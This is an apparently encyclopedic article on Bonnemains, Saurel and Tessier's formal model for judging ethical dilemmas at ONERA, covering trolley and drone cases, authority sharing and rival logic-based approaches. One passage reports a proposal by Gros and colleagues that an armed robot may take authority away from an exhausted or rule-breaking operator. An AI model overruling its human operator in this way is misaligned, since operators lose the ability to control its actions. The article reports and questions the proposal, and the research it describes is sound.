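# Vincent Bonnemains and French research on formal machine ethics

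## The French research programme behind the model

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make software take moral considerations into account when choosing an action. Researchers in formal machine ethics write moral theories in logic or mathematics, so that a computer can apply a theory to a described situation and a person can check every step. Vincent Bonnemains, a French researcher in this field, worked with Claire Saurel and Catherine Tessier at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, on a formal model for situations in which every option breaks some moral principle. For each option, the model computes whether it is acceptable under each of several moral theories.

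The model came out of doctoral research. Its first version appeared in Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, a paper for a workshop in The Hague in August 2016. Bonnemains's affiliations in that paper were ONERA and University Paul Sabatier. The revised version appeared in Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, *Embedded ethics*, in January 2018. ONERA then advertised a follow-up doctorate in *Elaboration de justifications de décisions pour un agent autonome* (2019). The advertisement credits "a previous thesis" with the formalism and cites the 2018 article, of which Bonnemains is the first author.

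Tessier took her doctorate in 1988 and worked for years on missions that people and uncrewed vehicles carry out together. She is also ONERA's research integrity and ethics officer and, according to the biography published by CCNE, the French national ethics committee, she sits on the defence ministry's ethics committee. In a March 2026 lecture, *Éthique et intelligence artificielle*, Tessier (2026) argued that ethical reflection has to accompany a technology from its origin, because afterwards is too late. Her work with Bonnemains is one attempt to make that reflection part of the engineering.

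### Two trolley cases and three frameworks

The 2016 paper opens with two stories from moral philosophy. In the trolley case, a trolley that cannot stop is heading for five people working on the track. You can move a switch to divert it to another track, where one person is working. In the footbridge case, the trolley is heading for the same five people, but there is no switch. You are on a bridge beside a man heavy enough to stop the trolley, and pushing him onto the track would kill him but save the five.

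Both cases weigh one death against five, yet many people who would move the switch would not push the man. A formal account of moral judgement should be able to represent that difference, even if it does not determine who is right.

Both stories are ethical dilemmas. Bonnemains and colleagues define an ethical dilemma as a situation in which no decision is possible without overriding one of our principles. Doing nothing counts as a decision, so the bystander who leaves the switch alone also overrides a principle. ONERA later applied the definition to robots, describing a dilemma as a situation in which each available decision goes against at least one moral value of a human being who would have to decide in the robot's place. This definition does not require the robot to have values of its own.

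The model contains three ethical frameworks, which are general ways of judging decisions. Under utilitarian ethics (the 2016 paper uses the broader term, consequentialist ethics), only the results of a decision matter. The best decision is the one that does the most good or the least harm, whatever the means, so a utilitarian who counts lives judges the trolley and footbridge cases the same way.

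In deontological ethics, an act is right or wrong because of its nature, whatever its results. Lying and killing, for example, are wrong in themselves. This is difficult to program because the nature of an act depends on its context. Bonnemains and colleagues point out that denouncing a criminal and denouncing someone in 1945 are unlikely to be judged the same way. They are also unsure how to classify inaction, such as whether it is bad to keep quiet when you hear one person lie to another.

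The Doctrine of Double Effect permits an act with both good and bad effects on three conditions: the act is not itself bad, the harm is neither the goal nor the means to it, and the harm is proportionate to the good. The two stories differ on the second condition. In the bridge story, the man's death is the means of saving the five, but in the switch story the lone worker's death is not, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

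In 2016 the ONERA group left out virtue ethics, the third of the three families that philosophers usually list. Virtue ethics asks whether an agent is becoming honest, generous or brave, and the group found it hard to attribute such qualities to a machine. They used the doctrine instead, although it is not one of the three families, because it brings in causality and proportionality.

In the ETHICAA white paper *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), Bonnemains, Tessier and partners from other laboratories warn that an "ethical framework" in a machine is knowledge in calculable form, far narrower than what philosophers mean by the term. They compare it to the emotions that a robot can simulate, and insist that coding such a framework never makes the machine moral.

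### Rules, cases and mixtures

Writing down a theory is one of several ways to get moral considerations into a machine. *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, by Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, classified these ways in 2012, when ONERA was beginning to connect robotics with ethics.

In a top-down approach, the designers choose a theory or a body of rules and program the robot to follow it. The rules are general and people can understand them, but no set of rules covers every situation, and general rules don't account for the particulars of a mission. In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns from examples or from rewards for morally satisfactory behaviour. This makes it more flexible, but training takes a long time and the robot may still behave in unwanted ways. Its decisions are also harder to trace, and a robot is difficult to repair if nobody can reconstruct why it acted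 as it did. Hybrid approaches combine some theory with some learning. Gros and colleagues considered them the most promising for armed robots, though slow to compute.

In this survey, Gros and colleagues classified two of the research lines that later sections compare with the ONERA model. They placed an early logic program by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, among the top-down approaches. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, American pioneers of machine ethics, derive principles from cases, and Gros and colleagues classified their work as hybrid.

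The ONERA model is top-down by this classification, since people write all three frameworks and the program learns nothing. Tessier had earlier preferred hybrids, but this model differs from the usual top-down program, which follows one theory. Bonnemains and colleagues apply several theories to the same decision and keep the answers separate. They had concluded that no single framework suits every situation. Gros and colleagues had already suggested something similar, that top-down theories serve better as heuristics for ethical reasoning than as rules to obey.

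### Who is in control

ONERA came to ethics through the practical problem of deciding who controls what when a person and a robot carry out a mission together. Tessier and Dehais (2012) set out this problem most fully in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*. Frédéric Dehais led the human-factors team at ISAE, the aeronautics and space institute in Toulouse.

Engineers had mostly treated the matter as one of autonomy, meaning how much the machine may do alone and who may change that. Tessier and Dehais objected that engineers were then examining only the machine and treating the operator as an infallible last resort, when operators make mistakes. They preferred to speak of authority, a relation between two agents over some resource, which applies to the human and the machine in the same terms.

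In their definition, agent X has authority over a resource R with respect to agent Y if X can control R to the detriment of Y. The resource might be the navigation of a robot. Authority comes in three strengths:

- *Access*: X can use R to achieve a goal.
- *Pre-emptability*: X can take R away from Y as soon as X needs it.
- *Control guarantee*: once X controls R, Y cannot take it back.

Authority sharing is the division of power over resources between operator and robot, so any power one gains, the other loses. If the operator obtains a control guarantee over navigation, for example, the robot can no longer pre-empt. If both have only access, each must wait for the other to release control, and they cooperate. If both can pre-empt, they can take control from each other indefinitely, which is inefficient and can be dangerous. The division of authority may change during a mission, and an earlier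 paper by Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, *Authority management in human-robot systems*, presents a controller for such changes. The controller uses a graph of the resources that both agents can control and adapts the behaviour of the robot or the human when they conflict over one.

In this vocabulary, a conflict exists when one agent's goal prevents the other from reaching one of its own. Either agent can start one by taking over. An operator may do so because he suspects a failure, and a machine because the operator's command would push an aircraft outside its safe flight limits or because the radio link is poor. Usually the plan has changed without one party noticing, or the operator misunderstands the situation. The conflict then absorbs the operator's attention, so he misses alarms (psychologists call this attentional tunnelling), understands the situation even less, and is more surprised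 by the machine's next action.

Tessier and Dehais report an experiment that shows the effect. Participants supervised a ground robot from a distance and took manual control to identify a target. At that moment the experimenter triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start returning to base on its own. The screen showed the change in three places, but nine of the 13 participants looked at none of them and kept steering towards the target.

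In a second experiment, with 11 people, the researchers replaced the video image the operator was concentrating on with a message about the battery for four seconds. Nine participants handed control back at once. The other two said they had understood but thought they had time to finish. The groups are small, but the contrast is large, and extra alarms are unlikely to have produced it because the operators had already missed three indications.

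Gros and colleagues applied the idea to armed robots, which raise moral difficulties that a flat battery does not. They proposed that in an ethical conflict the operator should receive authority, while the robot displays relevant information and acts as an "ethical handrail" for principles of the laws of war, such as the distinction between combatants and civilians. In the same paper, however, they proposed that the robot may take authority away from an operator who is exhausted or breaks the agreed rules. They were preparing a simulation in which the operator would be led into immoral behaviour and the robot would have to step in. Because their software could not yet observe the operator, the robot would rely on evaluations of actions fixed beforehand.

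Unlike a robot that advises, a robot that overrules can be built only if someone has already decided which behaviour is wrong, and nobody can decide that in a true dilemma.

### ETHICAA

The ETHICAA project (Ethics and Autonomous Agents) funded work on these questions. The French National Research Agency (ANR) supported it with 993,788 euros for 48 months from January 2014, according to the agency's record, *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*. ETHICAA's own page lists a duration of 55 months, which fits better with the white paper's date of July 2018.

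Grégory Bonnet of the GREYC laboratory in Caen coordinated the project. The other partners were ONERA, Ganascia's laboratory LIP6 in Paris, the Institut Henri Fayol in Saint-Étienne, the Institut Mines-Télécom, which covered the human and social sciences, and Ardans, a knowledge management company. The partners wanted to define what an autonomous agent would have to be to manage ethical conflicts. The project defined an agent as a program or robot that can act, perceive and communicate, and also counted human operators and users as agents.

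The team set out its plan in *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014). They distinguished four kinds of ethical conflict: within one agent, whose rules may be inconsistent; between an agent and the principles of the system it belongs to; between an agent and its human operator or user; and among several agents. In their view, none of these has a good solution, but a decision may still be better or worse informed, and it should rest on an assessment of the arguments and values at stake. They planned to represent several ethical principles, detect the conflicts between them, and then combine them in a decision procedure with more than one moral viewpoint.

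They also proposed measuring the system's success by the share of known conflicts it detects, how far it strays from its goal and which principles it infringes, and how well it explains its decisions to people. Human experts were to grade the explanations subjectively.

ETHICAA had two areas of application, robotics and privacy. The robotics case was an uncrewed aircraft that a person and an artificial agent operate jointly. The privacy case was a social network in which artificial agents manage the privacy settings of people's accounts. Belloni and colleagues give a more everyday example of a privacy conflict, in which a scheduling assistant negotiates meetings for a user who has asked it to hide part of the diary from a certain colleague. The difficulty is how far the assistant may mislead others to honour that request.

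Their robotics example introduces Bonnemains's subject. A failure forces an uninhabited aircraft to crash, and it can reach only two sites, a small village and an outpost where relatives of the operator are staying. The operator can choose the site, leave the choice to the machine, or wait for the machine's choice and then overrule it. The question is whether the machine should be able to take authority from someone with so personal a stake, or should explain the disagreement and negotiate. Unlike the authority conflict of 2012, this one is ethical, and a message about a battery would not end it.

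Fiona Berreby, who worked on the project at LIP6 with Ganascia and Gauvain Bourgne, was writing logic programs for the same trolley dilemma and Doctrine of Double Effect that Bonnemains studied. She and Bonnemains both helped write the white paper. In their 2016 paper, Bonnemains and colleagues name two works from ETHICAA laboratories as their inspiration. They took their interest in causality from the one by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, and their style of judging decisions from the one by Nicolas Cointe, Bonnet and Olivier Boissier.

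They also complained that Berreby's group reduced proportionality to a count of lives saved, and that Cointe's did not explain how an agent determines that an action is right. Because the ONERA group and Berreby's each knew what the other was doing, the resemblance between the ONERA model and Berreby's programs is weak evidence that two teams independently found the right way to formalise a dilemma, and the differences are more informative.

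### An experiment with operators

*Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts* (Collart, Gateau and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether an operator would pay attention if a robot offered a moral choice of its own. The team, which included Ève Fabre and Tessier, came from ONERA and ISAE and turned the case of the failing aircraft into a laboratory task.

Twenty-two participants supervised ten simulated aerial robots surveying a city. To keep them busy, the researchers had them continuously manage flight parameters and memorise and carry out instructions. Then a robot was damaged, and the participant had to choose where it would crash. The published abstract, *Human-robot systems facing ethical conflicts* (2015), specifies that both possible crash areas were inhabited in the moral condition and neither was in the control condition. Each time, the screen displayed the robot's default choice,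 which the participant could accept or change. One group faced the moral condition first, and the other started with the control condition.

The researchers recorded decision times and tracked the participants' gaze. They also measured blood oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex with near-infrared light, because earlier brain research had linked that region to impersonal moral dilemmas. The participants then filled in a questionnaire.

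The researchers had expected people to distrust the robot's default choice. Eye-tracking showed that 19 of the 22 participants never saw it. Only one participant let the robot decide, but this is weak evidence of distrust because almost nobody had noticed the robot's proposal.

The other predictions were not clearly confirmed either. Participants took 14.1 seconds on average in the moral case and 11.9 in the control case, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few participants and standard deviations of around eight seconds, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of two seconds. Contrary to the hypothesis, decision time depended on which case came first, perhaps because the first crash surprised people. Oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex changed significantly in the predicted direction, but Collart and colleagues did not count this as confirmation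 because surprise, the sensitivity of the sensor or the participants' movements might explain it.

One prediction held, as all participants gave questionnaire answers that matched what they had done. Collart and colleagues interpreted the choices of 18 of the 22 as utilitarian, with the number of people and their youth among the reasons.

The authors rightly called the protocol preliminary, since the trial was too small to establish how operators treat a machine's moral advice. It did reveal faults in the apparatus, and the authors blamed the design of the crash decision window and the slow, coarse brain sensor. For the next round, they planned to record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp and to repeat each type of crash 40 times so that surprise would wear off.

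This still points to a problem for an adviser robot. The operators overlooked the default much as the earlier group had overlooked the battery alarms, and they decided within about 15 seconds. They might also overlook moral arguments shown on a screen.

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier introduced their model in 2016. They describe it as a first step towards designing an authority-sharing manager for a robot and a human being who face a decision with ethical issues. The two may see the possible decisions differently, so the manager needs arguments for and against each one, stated more exactly than ordinary language allows. Each framework's judgement, with the reason for it, would provide those arguments. The researchers also hoped that an artificial agent could use the same judgements to reach a decision by itself, so it was still unclear whether the program was meant to advise or decide. In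 either role, it would first have to represent the switch, the bridge and the people on the track.

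## How the model turns a dilemma into judgements

The ONERA model starts from a list of facts describing the world before anyone makes a decision. Each fact is a variable about one item (a person, a group, a machine) with two opposed values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead". The footbridge case needs only two facts, one for the man on the bridge and one for the five people on the track. At the start, all six are alive.

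Two functions then carry the computation forward. The first, Event, links each decision to what happens as a result. If you push the man, the trolley hits him, and if you do nothing, it hits the five. The second, Consequence, takes the event and the initial state and returns a new state, made up of the same facts with some of the values changed. Two more functions, Positive and Negative, sort the facts of the new state into those that are beneficial and those that are undesirable from the agent's point of view, the agent being the program that has to decide. For the push, the whole chain is:

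push the man → trolley hits the man → [man dead, five alive] → positive {five alive}, negative {man dead}

Each ethical framework takes these sets, or the decision itself, and returns a judgement: acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

Most earlier work in the field reasoned about actions. Bonnemains and colleagues preferred decisions because the world changes whether or not the agent acts, and other agents also change it. A program that reasons only about actions has difficulty representing a choice not to intervene or to let someone else act. Their model counts doing nothing as a decision, so it assigns an event, a resulting state and a judgement to the bystander who stands still, just as it does to one who acts. The researchers note that the scheme is close to event calculus, a logical language for stating which events make which properties of the world true or false over time.

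The model also depends on some large assumptions. The agent knows every available decision and all the effects of each. Every human life has the same value, which the authors call a strong assumption and make to avoid comparing the value of lives. Finally, someone has already recognised the situation as a dilemma. The ETHICAA white paper proposes a test for recognising one, under which a situation is a dilemma if every decision is unsatisfactory, either because it has at least one negative consequence or because it is bad by nature. This test is very broad, since a choice between two trains that both arrive slightly late would qualify.

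### Three judgement functions

The utilitarian function compares decisions with one another. Decision d1, which leads to state s1, is better than decision d2, which leads to state s2, if and only if

Positive(s1) ≻ Positive(s2) and Negative(s1) ≻ Negative(s2)

where ≻ means "is preferable to". Among negative facts, the preferable set is the less bad one. A decision must therefore offer both the greater good and the lesser evil. If it does, it is acceptable and its rival is unacceptable. If neither decision wins on both counts, both are undetermined. Where there are more than two decisions, an acceptable one has to beat all the others, and any decision that loses to another is unacceptable even if there is no overall winner.

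This is stricter than the utilitarianism in most textbooks, which combines benefits and harms into one total. The model doesn't combine them, so its judgement is undetermined when one decision does vastly more good than its rival but slightly more harm.

The deontological function uses only the nature of the decision, not its consequences. It returns "acceptable" if the nature is good or neutral and "unacceptable" if it is bad. Assigning the nature is the difficult part, and the model contains no method for it. The designers enter pushing the man as bad and doing nothing as neutral. In the 2016 version, a nature could also be undetermined, and the judgement was then undetermined too. The 2018 version has no such value, although Bonnemains and colleagues still say there that judging the nature of some decisions may be impossible.

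The double-effect function turns the doctrine's three conditions into tests, and a decision is acceptable only if it passes them all. The first is the deontological function's own test. The second, the means test, requires that no negative fact bring about a positive one:

for every fn in Negative(s), there is no fp in Positive(s) such that fn ⊢ F fp

The operator F comes from temporal logic and means "eventually", so fn ⊢ F fp means that fn leads to fp in all possible futures. In the footbridge dilemma, the man's death leads to the survival of the five people.

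The last test is proportionality, written Negative(s) ⊑ Positive(s). One fact is proportional to another if it is less important than the other or close to it in importance. Every fact is proportional to itself, as a slap is to a slap, but the relation between two different facts does not always hold in reverse. In an example from the 2016 paper by Bonnemains and colleagues, hitting someone who threatens you with a gun is proportional, but threatening someone with a gun because they hit you is not.

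Philosophers usually include intention in the doctrine as well. One formulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* requires the agent to intend the good effect and not the evil one. The ONERA model does not represent intention. Its authors assume instead that the agent never wishes for a negative fact, which rules out harm as an end and leaves only harm as a means to test. Another traditional formulation adds that an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. The model cannot apply this condition because its double-effect function evaluates each decision without reference to the alternatives.

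### Verdicts on the trolley and the footbridge

For both stories, the designers specify that five people alive is preferable to one, and one death to five. They also specify that one death is proportional to saving five lives, but five deaths are not proportional to saving one. They treat moving the switch as neutral. With these inputs, Bonnemains and colleagues obtained the following judgements.

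| Case | Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Move the switch | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Trolley | Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Footbridge | Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Footbridge | Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The model matches the common intuition that the two cases differ, since moving the switch is acceptable under all three frameworks and pushing the man is acceptable under only one.

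Much of that difference comes from the inputs, especially the entry that pushing is bad. The means test is better grounded because it depends on what causes what in the story. If the designers relabelled the push as neutral, it would be acceptable under the deontological function but would still fail under double effect.

The doctrine of double effect permits neither option on the footbridge. Pushing the man is proportionate but fails the other two tests, while doing nothing passes those two but fails on proportionality, because five deaths are too great a harm to accept for one life. This result follows from treating inaction as a decision whose consequences include the five deaths. It fits the definition of a dilemma well enough, but an operator who consulted only this framework would have no permitted option.

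The 2016 paper also measures how similar the frameworks are, by the share of decisions on which they give the same judgement. In the table above, the utilitarian and deontological columns agree on one decision out of four. Double effect agrees with the utilitarian column on three and with the deontological column on two. When the ONERA group included a drone case, they also found double effect close to both of the others, and explained this by the rules it shares with each. The pattern is weak evidence about the moral theories themselves, because there are so few cases and the designers chose the inputs.

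### Comparing sets of facts

In the trolley cases each set contains a single fact, so comparing sets is easy. When a decision has several good or bad results, the model needs an aggregation criterion, a rule for using comparisons between single facts to compare sets of facts. Bonnemains and colleagues adapted two criteria from work that Saurel published with Cayrol and Royer in 1993. Let R be a relation between facts, either preference or proportionality, and let F and G be sets of facts.

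- *EachForOne*: F R G if and only if ∀f ∈ F, ∃g ∈ G such that f R g
- *OneForEach*: F R G if and only if ∀g ∈ G, ∃f ∈ F such that f R g

When applied to proportionality, EachForOne requires every harm to be proportional to at least one benefit, while OneForEach requires every benefit to have at least one harm proportional to it.

The 2016 paper calls the criteria "democratic" and "elitist" and illustrates them with a man named Sam who wants a candy. If he steals it, he will feel guilty and be punished. He considers the guilt proportional to having a candy, but not the punishment. The theft fails under EachForOne because no benefit is proportional to the punishment. It passes under OneForEach because the candy is the only benefit and the guilt is proportional to it.

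OneForEach is a strange test of proportionality. One mild harm is enough for a decision to pass, however many terrible harms it also causes. An extra benefit can make a decision fail, because each benefit needs a harm small enough to match it. EachForOne is closer to what people normally mean by proportionate, but it doesn't add harms up. A decision that caused a hundred injuries would pass if each injury, taken alone, were proportional to the same benefit.

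The choice of criterion also affects the utilitarian function. Bonnemains and colleagues add a fact to the footbridge case, "not becoming a murderer", and suppose that the agent ranks it above five lives, and five lives above one. Pushing the man has one positive result (five alive), while doing nothing has two (the man alive, and no murder). Pushing has the better set of results under EachForOne, because the agent prefers five people alive to the man alive, but not under OneForEach, because no positive result of pushing outranks avoiding murder.

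The authors stop there, but their formulas have a further consequence. Under OneForEach, doing nothing has the better set of positive facts. If the negative facts are ranked in mirror order, with becoming a murderer as the worst, they favour doing nothing under EachForOne and pushing under OneForEach, in each case the opposite of what the positive facts favour. Neither decision wins on both counts, so the one additional fact has left both undetermined whichever criterion the designers choose, though the verdict had looked secure.

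### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues designed their own case to test the model harder. In a war, a drone is sent to destroy an automated missile launcher, which is programmed to target a strategic ammunition factory on the drone's own side. Before the drone gets there, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone, and the launcher will then probably attack the factory. Alternatively, the drone can destroy the launcher, which protects the factory but lets the missile hit the civilians.

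The description has four facts: whether the civilians are safe, whether the drone is undamaged, whether it has reached its goal, and whether the factory is out of danger. Interposing has one positive result, the safety of the civilians, and three negative ones. Pursuing the goal has the opposite result for all four facts.

The dilemma does not specify how many civilians there are or what the factory is worth. If human safety and material goods cannot be compared, both decisions are undetermined under utilitarian ethics. The authors therefore assign each fact to a field, here "human" or "goods", and rank the human field higher. Any benefit to humans is then preferable to any benefit to goods, and any damage to goods is preferable to any harm to humans. Interposing is preferable for both benefits and harms under either aggregation criterion, so it is acceptable and pursuing the goal is unacceptable.

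The deontological function is no help in choosing. The authors stipulate that both decisions are good, and both are therefore acceptable.

Under double effect, interposing is acceptable in nature, and it is proportionate by either criterion because the authors stipulate that each of the three losses is proportional to keeping the civilians safe. But it fails the means test because, in their encoding, the destruction of the drone is what preserves the civilians. A negative fact therefore brings about a positive one, which makes the decision unacceptable. The authors are uneasy with this result, writing that the doctrine forbids self-sacrifice even though one might expect a machine to be sacrificed when a human life is in danger.

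Defenders of the doctrine have usually avoided that conclusion. One of the doctrine's standard applications, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade. He intends to shield the others and merely foresees his own death, so his act is permissible. An engineer could likewise encode the drone's position in the missile's path as the means and its destruction as a side effect. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm as a means, and the same should hold when the soldier jumps. The ONERA encoding is therefore defensible on the question of what counts as a means.

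The breadth of the test is harder to defend, because it excludes any decision in which a negative fact produces a positive one. The encyclopedia gives amputating a limb to save a life as an example of harm that people may cause as a means to a good end, but the model's test would rule it out. The doctrine usually concerns grave harms such as the death of a human being, and the destruction of a drone is hardly that grave. The ban on the drone's self-sacrifice therefore comes more from the encoding than from the doctrine.

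Pursuing the goal passes the means test, since harming the civilians does nothing to save the drone or the factory or to destroy the launcher, so the judgement depends on proportionality. The authors stipulate that harm to humans is proportional to keeping the factory safe, but not to keeping the drone undamaged. EachForOne requires the harm to be proportional to at least one benefit. Keeping the factory safe meets that requirement, so the decision is acceptable. OneForEach requires every benefit to have a harm proportional to it. The drone's survival is too small a benefit to have one, so the decision is unacceptable. If the designers had listed the factory as the only benefit, pursuing the goal would have passed under both criteria.

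The stipulation about the factory is hard to reconcile with the ranking of fields. In the utilitarian function, any fact about humans outranks any fact about goods, however large or small either is, which the authors concede could lead to questionable conclusions. In the double-effect function, harm to humans has an importance lower than or close to that of an undamaged factory. The two statements do not formally contradict each other, because preference and proportionality are separate relations and no rule of the model connects them. The words "close to" also leave room for someone who values the civilians slightly more than the factory, but the utilitarian ranking is much stronger than that, since it places even a broken finger above the loss of a whole factory.

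The frameworks disagree about pursuing the goal partly because the designers weighed harm to the civilians differently in the two functions, although different moral theories may be entitled to weigh the same harm differently. If the designers had carried the ranking over, no harm to humans would ever have been proportional to saving goods. Pursuing the goal would then also fail under EachForOne, and double effect would reject both of the drone's options, as it does in the footbridge dilemma.

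### What the designers have to supply

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge how much the results depend on such choices. They do not explain where the orderings of preference and proportionality come from. Some would have to be set by hand, others might be learned, and some pairs of facts may have no ordering. Preferences also shift with context. In the 2016 paper's example, a person would accept some pain to stop a falling crystal glass with a foot but would not cut a finger to get back a ring.

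The model treats all facts as certain, but a real drone could miss the missile. Its opposed pairs of values are also sometimes too crude. The authors point out that a destroyed drone can never reach its goal, which is different from not having reached it, and they suggest a third value, "compromised". The utilitarian function also doesn't follow consequences beyond the first new state. It counts the factory as goods, although an army that loses its ammunition may lose lives later.

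The model includes only facts whose values change as a result of the decision, but people still choose and calibrate the sensors and interpret the data. The ETHICAA white paper treats some selection as unavoidable, because consequences have further consequences without end. It adds that an agent that fails to detect a negative consequence may not recognise a dilemma, and that the same situation can be a dilemma for one agent and not for another.

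The 2018 version still leaves out virtue ethics, on the grounds that virtue has to be kept up over time, since being generous once does not make anyone generous. The model judges single decisions and keeps no record of earlier ones, so it cannot represent virtue in this sense.

The model also keeps the three judgements separate. Bonnemains and colleagues give no rule for combining them into one choice, and only mention voting systems, game theory and multi-criteria methods as possibilities. A simple vote would not settle the drone case, because the result depends on a technical setting. Interposing is acceptable under two frameworks. Pursuing the goal is acceptable under two with EachForOne, which produces a tie, and under one with OneForEach, which makes interposing the winner. In its 2019 advertisement for a follow-up doctorate, ONERA asked instead for justifications that a human designer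 or operator could use to compare the judgements. It called them especially necessary when frameworks disagree about a decision or when one framework gives several decisions the same judgement, both of which happen in the drone case.

Bonnemains and colleagues respond to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a formal model lets people identify and locate subjectivity more precisely than ordinary language does. The drone case supports them, because anyone who objects to the verdict that harming the civilians is acceptable can trace it to one stipulated proportionality and one choice of criterion, and can change either. Their reply is weaker for facts the designers left out, such as the number of civilians near the shed, because the model contains no line about them to dispute.

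## How Ganascia, Berreby and the Andersons formalise ethics

A program can't evaluate a decision morally until people have given it some moral content. The systems that Bonnemains and colleagues reviewed in 2018 differ mostly in how much people must enter and how much the program derives. Ganascia and Berreby write moral theories as logic programs, while the Andersons' programs learn from cases that people have already judged. Bonnemains and colleagues object to each approach, usually in a sentence or two, and some of their objections are stronger than others.

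### Ganascia on lying to a murderer

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more premises. Moral rules rarely work like that, because most have exceptions. In non-monotonic logic, new information can cancel a conclusion. For example, you may infer that a bird can fly, then drop that inference when you learn that it is a penguin.

*Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) uses these logics to compare three moral philosophies on whether someone hiding a friend in occupied France may lie when the Gestapo ask where the friend is. Immanuel Kant held that one must tell the truth even then. His critic Benjamin Constant replied that morality contains many principles, and that we should apply the one that best fits the situation.

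Ganascia wrote each philosophy in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions that the rules allow. Each of these "answer sets" describes one possible world. He expresses exceptions with the operator "not", which means "cannot be proved". Under a rule such as "do A if A achieves the goal and not unjust(A)", an act that achieves the goal is allowed unless the program can prove it unjust.

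Ganascia's Aristotelian program compares acts by their worst consequences. People must supply the consequences of each act and a relation, "worse", that ranks them. Ganascia specified that telling the truth leads to a murder, and that lying is worse than anything else unless it has been declared better. He gave murder the same rule. Lying and murder then each count as worse than the other, so the answer sets are split evenly between telling the truth and lying. To keep only the lie, he had to add a line declaring a lie better than a murder, and he concedes that no general principle justifies it.

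The Kantian program extends any maxim the agent adopts to everybody and rejects the maxim if nobody can then be trusted. A right to lie fails this test, and the program does not rank consequences, so the agent must tell the truth even though a friend dies as a result. The program can still represent individual liars. When Ganascia adds that Peter lies to prevent murders, the only effect is that the agent stops trusting Peter.

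To formalise Constant's position, Ganascia wrote two principles: tell the truth to people who deserve it, and lie to those who do not. Someone does not deserve the truth if telling it would lead to something worse than a lie. Every answer set now contains the lie, even though no line of the program ranks this lie above this murder. The result depends on how the rule for deserving the truth is written. That rule checks whether murder is worse than lying but not the reverse, which the two earlier rules would also support.

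Bonnemains and colleagues accept that non-monotonic logic can manage such conflicts, but object that somebody has to model every exception. They cite Ganascia's journal article of the same year, which is also about lying. Their objection is correct for the Aristotelian program, where the exception is a line added by hand, but too strong for the one based on Constant's view, where a single rule covers the Gestapo, a murderer and anyone else who would use the truth to do something worse than a lie.

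But that rule covers only one kind of exception. Ganascia also mentions someone who wants to work undisturbed and tells everyone that he has appointments. An interruption is hardly worse than a lie, so anyone who thinks this lie is acceptable would have to add another principle. Programmers using Constant's approach must therefore foresee each kind of exception, though not every instance.

### Berreby's separation of facts from ethics

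Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already modelled the trolley cases in logic, but their code labelled the killing as intentional when the agent pushes the man and as unintentional when the agent moves the switch. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), Fiona Berreby and her colleagues Bourgne and Ganascia objected that such a program is "told" whether the outcome fits the moral rule. It contains no account of why one killing is a means and the other a side effect, and each new story needs a new program.

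They therefore built an ethics-free model of the world and put a layer of moral rules on top. The lower layer is a version of event calculus, which the ONERA model resembles. Its events are either actions, which the agent chooses, or automatic events, which happen whenever their conditions hold. People supply the starting situation, the available actions, and the conditions and effects of every event.

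In their scene, the train starts at section 0 of the main track. Five people stand on section 4 and one person stands on section 3 of a side track. The agent can push an onlooker from a bridge onto section 2. If the train and a person are on the same section, a crash kills the person and stops the train.

From this the program derives two causal relations:

- *Consequence*: an event has as its consequences the properties it makes true, the events that those properties help to bring about, and so on down the chain.
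- *Prevention*: event E1 prevents event E2 if E1 removes a condition on which E2 depends, directly or further up the chain, all the other conditions for E2 hold, and E2 does not happen.

Berreby and colleagues defined consequence by following the causal chain because asking whether the result would have happened anyway gives wrong answers. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own. Suzy broke the bottle even though it would have broken without her. Prevention, however, needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the requirement about other conditions provides it without a second simulation.

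The upper layer contains a list of rights, here the right to stay alive. An event that removes a right is undesirable. The most important of the double-effect rules for the trolley cases forbids using one bad event to avert another:

impermissible(A) ← consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2), undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2)

If the agent moves the switch, the train runs along the side track and kills one person at section 3. The solver derives that moving the switch prevents the train from hitting the five people, because the train has left the main track. The death on the side track prevents nothing, so the rule does not apply. One death is also fewer than five, so the action is permissible.

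If the agent pushes the onlooker, he lands on section 2, where the train hits him. This crash takes the train off the track before it reaches section 4, so the solver derives that the crash with the onlooker prevents the crash with the five. The rule forbids the push because it leads to one undesirable event that prevents another.

Berreby's program reaches the same verdict on pushing as the ONERA model, but with less input from its designers. ONERA's designers enter the fact that the man's death leads to the five surviving, whereas Berreby's program derives this from the positions of the train and the people. ONERA's designers also enter pushing as bad in itself. Berreby and colleagues treat it as morally neutral in itself because it only changes where somebody stands, unlike lying and stealing, which they consider wrong by nature. Their program rejects the push solely because of what it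 causes.

The two models differ more over inaction. In the 2015 model, the agent must choose exactly one action, switch or push, and cannot do nothing. The single permitted answer therefore depends partly on the scene including both the switch and the bridge. The usual footbridge story has no switch, so the program would have no answer set, while the ONERA model can still show that both pushing and doing nothing fail the doctrine of double effect.

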